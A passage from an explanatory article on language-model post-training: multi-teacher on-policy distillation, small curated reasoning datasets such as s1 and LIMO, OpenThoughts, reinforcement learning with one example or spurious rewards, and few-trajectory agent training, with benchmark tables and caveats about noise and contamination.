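Olmo started well behind on all four tests. After post-training, it matched Qwen on MATH and led on BigBench-Hard and HumanEval+, but was still nearly 8 points behind on MMLU. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the knowledge gap mainly to Alibaba's distillation of the small Qwen 3 models from its largest one. That may be part of the reason, but the gap between the base models was already 12 points. Public post-training data seems to have made up for a weaker base model in procedural skills, but much less in factual knowledge. Qwen 3 8B still led clearly on some harder procedural tests, scoring 86.2% to Olmo's 75.2% on LiveCodeBench and 85.2% to 66.5% on ZebraLogic.

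The line between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. Before post-training, Ai2 gave Olmo 3 a "midtraining" phase on 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. This phase raised the 7B base model's average on a group of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Base models in 2025 had already been trained on much of the material that earlier projects saved for SFT, which is another reason a few examples can now have a large effect.

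### Specialist teachers and a single student

Company recipes changed again in 2026. Reinforcement learning had become the main stage of post-training, and teams found that mixing maths, coding and tool use in one run eventually improved one skill while weakening another. Several companies now train a separate specialist model for each domain and then combine them into one general model. Interconnects traces the usual method for combining them, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, to MiMo Flash V2, which the Chinese company Xiaomi described in January 2026.

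It has three steps. The company first trains a group of teachers from its base model, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning in one domain. The general model, or student, then writes its own answer to a prompt. Finally, the teacher for that domain reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. At position $t$, the loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student $\pi_S$ and teacher $\pi_T$:

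$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has generated so far. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible next steps in a calculation, and the maths teacher assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 1.36. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04.

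Ordinary distillation trains a student model on text the teacher wrote, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In this method, the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities show which token should have come next, even after a mistake. RLVR also uses the model's own answers, but it gives one reward for the whole answer, based on whether the final number is correct, whereas this method gives a signal at every token.

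DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) were each trained with more than ten teachers. NVIDIA ran the procedure twice because some teachers worked better when added after others. Other leading developers used different methods. MAI-Thinking-1 also combined specialists, but through SFT on their reasoning traces, while GLM-5 was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then tool use, then general requests.

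NVIDIA found that teachers trained in substantially different ways didn't combine well, probably because a student's answers differed from those in a teacher's SFT data. If that holds generally, an open project can't simply merge existing specialist models from different developers and would have to train its own.

### Why the simple public recipe fell behind

Lambert and Timbers recorded their conversation in the summer of 2026, shortly after Lambert left Ai2 and on Timbers's last day there. Lambert says Tülu 3's three stages were simpler than what companies were doing in 2024 but probably led to a similar result. He doesn't think this is still true, especially for reasoning models that use tools.

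His explanation is mostly about organization. A company can give each specialist model to a different team and merge the results, but Ai2 didn't have enough people to work that way. It therefore added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around large-scale reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had done with R1 in January 2025. Lambert thinks this was easier but limited how good Olmo 3 could become. Timbers is less critical of the schedule and says that about nine months from R1 to Olmo 3 wasn't bad.

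Most leading recipes have dropped DPO, but Olmo 3 still used it. Lambert hypothesizes that Olmo 3 needed DPO to reduce flaws that arose because its SFT answers came from other companies' models and were far from what its own base model would write. A company that generates SFT data with earlier versions of its own model would have fewer such flaws to fix. Timbers suspects that companies dropped DPO partly because it went out of fashion, since NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super still gained a lot from a traditional RLHF stage.

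These are informed opinions from people who built the public recipe, and no one has tested them by running both recipes on the same base model. Lambert isn't sure a DeepSeek-style recipe would have helped models as small as Olmo 3. The gains from Olmo 3.1's longer run also suggest that the simple recipe hadn't reached its limit.

### Open weights without open data

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, and the strongest of these come much closer to closed models than Olmo 3 does. But a company that publishes a model's weights usually keeps its demonstrations, training tasks and specialist teachers private, as Meta did with Llama. NVIDIA is a partial exception, since it released many datasets with Nemotron 3 Ultra. The success of models like DeepSeek's shows that several companies can build strong private datasets, although people sometimes cite it as proof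 that open data has caught up. Even a detailed recipe can be hard for outsiders to use, and Lambert says he can't give useful advice on one without spending about 20 hours a week on its details.

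## Reasoning and agent tasks: hundreds of examples or millions

Tülu 3 needed about a million supervised examples to come close to Meta's assistants across many skills. In early 2025, two groups reported that far fewer were enough for one skill, long step-by-step reasoning in mathematics. s1 used 1,000 examples and LIMO used 817. Both started from an Alibaba model that had already learned a great deal of maths, and used solutions written by strong reasoning models. Weaker starting models needed far more data.

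### How s1 and LIMO chose their examples

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from one collection of online maths problems. They used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, then cut the set down in stages.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 59,029 |
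| Remove questions on which the Gemini service failed | 54,116 |
| Remove formatting faults | 51,581 |
| Remove questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve | 24,496 |
| Sample across 50 subjects, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

The researchers exempted 384 of the final 1,000 questions from the later filters because they trusted the sources. They didn't require correct answers, because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the final 1,000 answers and judged only 53.6% correct.

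In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of maths problems. They removed those that a small Qwen maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that the best open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got wrong. Solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers studied the correct solutions and listed features the good ones shared, such as extra detail at difficult steps and frequent checking. They then used rules and a language model to select solutions with those features.

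Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with ordinary supervised training. For s1 this took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

Muennighoff and colleagues also added *budget forcing*, which needs no training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds three.

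### Scores on competition mathematics

The main test was AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. Each year's two papers have 30 problems in total, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA has expert science questions. Each model below has 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
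|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

s1 and LIMO both did better on AIME than o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, which scored 44.6%. That doesn't make them better models overall. o1-preview was ahead on GPQA with 73.3%, and neither study tested coding, conversation or safety.

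AIME scores are also very noisy, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one reasoning model on AIME 2024 more than 20 times and got scores from 60% to 80%. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, which reduces the noise, while Muennighoff and colleagues usually had the model answer once. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% in the LIMO tests and 26.7% in the s1 tests.

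### Does careful selection beat a larger set?

Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on two larger public sets. On AIME 2024 it scored 6.5% after 100,000 NuminaMath examples and 50.2% after OpenThoughts' 114,000, compared with LIMO's 57.1%. NuminaMath's solutions are much shorter than a reasoning model's, and training on them made the model worse. This is good evidence against training on many short solutions, but LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts is harder to interpret. The OpenThoughts model scored 39.0% on problems for schoolchildren, below the untuned model's 56.7%. This drop on easy problems may reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers more than lost ability.

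The s1 comparison is cleaner because the larger set contains the smaller one.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for variety alone | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The model trained on the full set of 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on s1's 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the full set's true effect lies between 13 points worse and 20 points better, so the experiment can't rule out that the extra 58,000 examples helped. But they weren't necessary for a strong score, and they raised the training time from 7 GPU-hours to 394.

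Selection explains only part of the gain. In a separate experiment, LIMO trained the Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 500 easy problems. Its AIME score rose to about 35%, roughly twice the untuned score. With 500 past AIME problems instead, it reached 51.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on long, careful solutions, even to easy problems, and choosing problems like those in the test added more.

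The choice of teacher model also mattered. Seven days after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's for the same 1,000 questions. Without budget forcing, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. R1-Distill scored 49.6%, so 1,000 examples appeared to match 800,000. But the *s1* appendix lists R1-Distill's score on AIME 2024 as 58.3%, well below the 72.6% that DeepSeek reported. Depending on which score is used, R1-Distill's lead over the retrained s1 model on AIME 2024 is either almost nothing or about 16 points.

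### Was the ability already in the model?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining includes so much reasoning that a model already has the ability, and that 1,000 examples only activate it. Ye and colleagues make the same argument and call the examples "cognitive templates". Both arguments extend the superficial alignment hypothesis from style to reasoning.

Neither group tested a base model, though. Before the thousand new examples were added, Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on more than a million supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, according to the company's Qwen2.5 technical report (2024).

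Qwen2.5 was also trained on an unusual amount of maths. According to Alibaba, its pretraining included data prepared for the specialist Qwen2.5-Math models, whose maths corpus exceeded a trillion tokens. The pretraining data seems to have included some test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test questions from their own training set, but they couldn't remove any from Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

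Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the AIME 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release and the retrained s1 still solved half of them. But a Qwen model's MATH-500 score is weak evidence of how it would do on new problems.

Changing the starting model is a more direct test of the claim. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. They credit the difference to the newer model's better pretraining. Alibaba had also improved its post-training between the two versions, so the experiment shows that earlier training mattered but not which stage made the difference.

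Model size had a similar effect. After training on the 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while a 7-billion-parameter one scored only 14.3%.

One result in *s1* seems to count against the claim. Muennighoff and colleagues had the untuned Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but this still did worse than s1. However, a majority vote can miss an ability that the model uses only occasionally. If the model gets a problem right in 5 of 64 attempts, the vote will usually be wrong, but training might still make correct answers more common.

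### OpenThoughts and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 in stages. The company first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate many answers, selected the best, and combined them with data for other tasks. This produced a supervised set of about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. It released these models as R1-Distill but did not release the examples.

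In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried to build a public replacement for proprietary data. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on successive versions of their dataset, starting from Bespoke-Stratos.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
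| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 800,000 | 51.3% | 38.0% | 33.2% | 48.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model needed about a million examples to match the score the 32-billion-parameter model reached with 17,000. Guha and colleagues also trained the smaller model on LIMO and on s1's questions with R1's traces, but it scored higher with their own data across dataset sizes, so "less is more" did not hold for a model this size.

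Size wasn't everything, since OpenThoughts3 is only slightly larger than OpenThoughts2 and scored 15 points higher on AIME 2025. Before building it, the researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples each, changing one step at a time. Several results went against common practice:

- **Sources.** Taking code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, and taking them from 16 gave 36.4. Each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so this measures a loss of quality along with a gain in variety.
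- **Repeated questions.** Sixteen different answers to each question worked about as well as one answer each to many more questions. At that rate, 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions.
- **Checking answers.** Removing maths answers that a GPT model judged wrong gave an average of 40.0. Removing the same number at random gave 41.6.
- **Teachers.** Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on most tests. On maths, the two students averaged 71.6 and 64.8.

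The result on checking fits s1's success with a set in which nearly half the answers were wrong. When questions are very hard, the answers a filter rejects may contain a lot of good reasoning before a mistake near the end. The result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary instruction data, because a wrong answer to a simple factual question contains no such reasoning.

A model trained on OpenThoughts3 scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-Distill 7B across 12 tests, making OpenThoughts3 one of the few public datasets to beat a company's private one by a wide margin. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek started from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used a different teacher. The public result also depends on Alibaba, which trained both the student model and its teacher, QwQ-32B.

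Larger supervised datasets have also kept improving bigger models. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports 75.8% on AIME 2024 for its 32-billion-parameter model and 79.2% for a 72-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can use even fewer problems, because the model writes a new set of solutions at every step. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each problem the model writes $G$ answers, a program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares it with the rest of the group:

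$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 2 answers out of 8 are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

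In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,200 problems. But a reward for correct formatting alone brought the model to about 65%, so about 29 of the 38 points came from learning to format answers. The remaining 9 points are still a surprising gain from one problem.

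Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Spurious Rewards* that training can improve a model's math scores even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. These wrong-answer and random rewards usually failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

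Their explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already had a useful habit of reasoning in Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. GRPO limits how far each update can move the model, and they argue this limit tends to favour whatever the model already does most. A large gain for a Qwen model therefore isn't evidence that the training problem taught it any maths. Some of the one-problem result probably has the same cause, although Wang, Yang and colleagues also got a gain, but a smaller one, with a Llama model.

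### Starting reinforcement learning with eight wrong sums

DeepSeek used its cold-start examples because an earlier model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied how good such examples need to be, using OLMo-2-1B, a small base model with public training data, and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

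Their most extreme training set had eight examples, each with a sum, one line of working and a wrong final answer in the required layout. One such example gives 655 + 115 as 26. The researchers did supervised training on these sets, then ran GRPO on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The scores below are the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Supervised training before GRPO | After GRPO |
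|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.30% |

They also trained on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors, in 360 variations. Supervised training on only wrong solutions averaged 13.80%, compared with 43.61% for correct ones. After GRPO, both reached about 60%.

Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches a model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning teaches it the reasoning. Form may matter so much here because of how GRPO works. Their checker accepts an answer only in one exact layout, so a model that rarely uses that layout gets almost no rewards, and it learns nothing from a group of answers that all go unrewarded. Eight examples are enough to show the layout. With 32 attempts instead of 2, the model without supervised training solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 points behind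 the others, so it could already solve many of them, but not reliably.

The two sets of eight examples differ only in whether the sums are right, and the incorrect set's 8-point lead is more likely to reflect variation between training runs than a benefit from wrong sums. With other set sizes, correct sums did about as well as wrong ones. The experiment also covers only one small model and one easy kind of maths. The model still practised on thousands of problems with known answers, so the eight examples did not replace a large dataset.

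### LIMI and the 2026 agent models

An *agent* carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. It is trained on *trajectories*, which are records of each step an agent took and the result. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from the group behind LIMO, claimed in *LIMI* that 78 trajectories were enough to train a strong agent. People collected the trajectories by working with GPT-5 on software development and research tasks.

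| Model | AgencyBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 other examples | 47.8% |
| LIMI (GLM-4.5 trained on 78 trajectories) | 73.5% |

LIMI's starting point, GLM-4.5, was already the best of the four company models on this test. The Chinese company Zhipu had designed it for agent work and trained it with reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The fair comparison is therefore with GLM-4.5, which LIMI beat by 28 points, still a large gain for 78 examples.

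The same research group developed AgencyBench, and its tasks are the kinds LIMI's trajectories cover. The 10,000 other examples came from a public coding-agent dataset, which matches the benchmark less closely. So the result is evidence that a few well-matched trajectories can adapt a capable agent to a particular style of work, but it doesn't show that 78 trajectories can turn a chatbot into an agent.

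Counting trajectories also makes the dataset sound smaller than it is. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reports an average of 45,000 tokens per trajectory. At that length, 78 trajectories contain about 3.5 million tokens, nearly five times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

Agents-A1 takes the opposite approach to LIMI, using a system that generates tasks and trajectories in bulk. For search tasks, a program follows links from page to page through a large wiki, and a language model turns the path into a question that hides identifying names and has the last page as its answer. Strong models then try to answer the question with search and coding tools on the live internet. More generally, one model proposes tasks, another solves them and a third checks the results. The checker rejects tasks that are ambiguously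 worded or have a shortcut to the answer, and trajectories that never consult the necessary evidence.

The team trained Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model, on all the domains with supervised learning, then used multi-teacher on-policy distillation to add the skills of specialist models in six domains. Agents-A1 scored 56.4 on SEAL-0, a search test, and 80.6 on IFBench, ahead of Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, which each have about a trillion parameters.

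This doesn't refute LIMI, because nobody has trained the Agents-A1 starting model on 78 trajectories and run the same tests. But it shows that developers who want an agent to work across many fields build environments that can produce and check new tasks. Much of the value is in those environments, which a downloaded file of finished trajectories doesn't include.

### When a few hundred examples are enough

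A few hundred examples seem to be enough when the starting model can already do the task some of the time. The examples then teach it which of its existing habits to use, such as checking its work or putting the answer where a program can find it. Qwen2.5-32B could already solve some competition maths problems, and GLM-4.5 could already complete some software tasks. Qwen1.5-32B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lacked this starting ability, and they remained far behind after training on small sets.

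Before collecting any data, a developer can check whether a small dataset is likely to be enough by sampling many answers to each task from the model and counting how often at least one is right. If correct answers turn up regularly, a small dataset or a short reinforcement learning run may make them reliable. If they almost never do, the developer probably needs a better base model or far more training data.

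For s1, LIMO and LIMI, companies that kept their data private did most of the earlier training. Alibaba and Zhipu supplied the starting models, and models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI wrote solutions. The eight sums come closest to an exception, because a short program can generate them and people wrote the GSM8K problems. Even this case depends on a proprietary model at an earlier stage. Ai2's paper on OLMo 2 lists a rewritten version of TinyGSM, whose solutions GPT-3.5 originally wrote, among the data for the last phase of pretraining.
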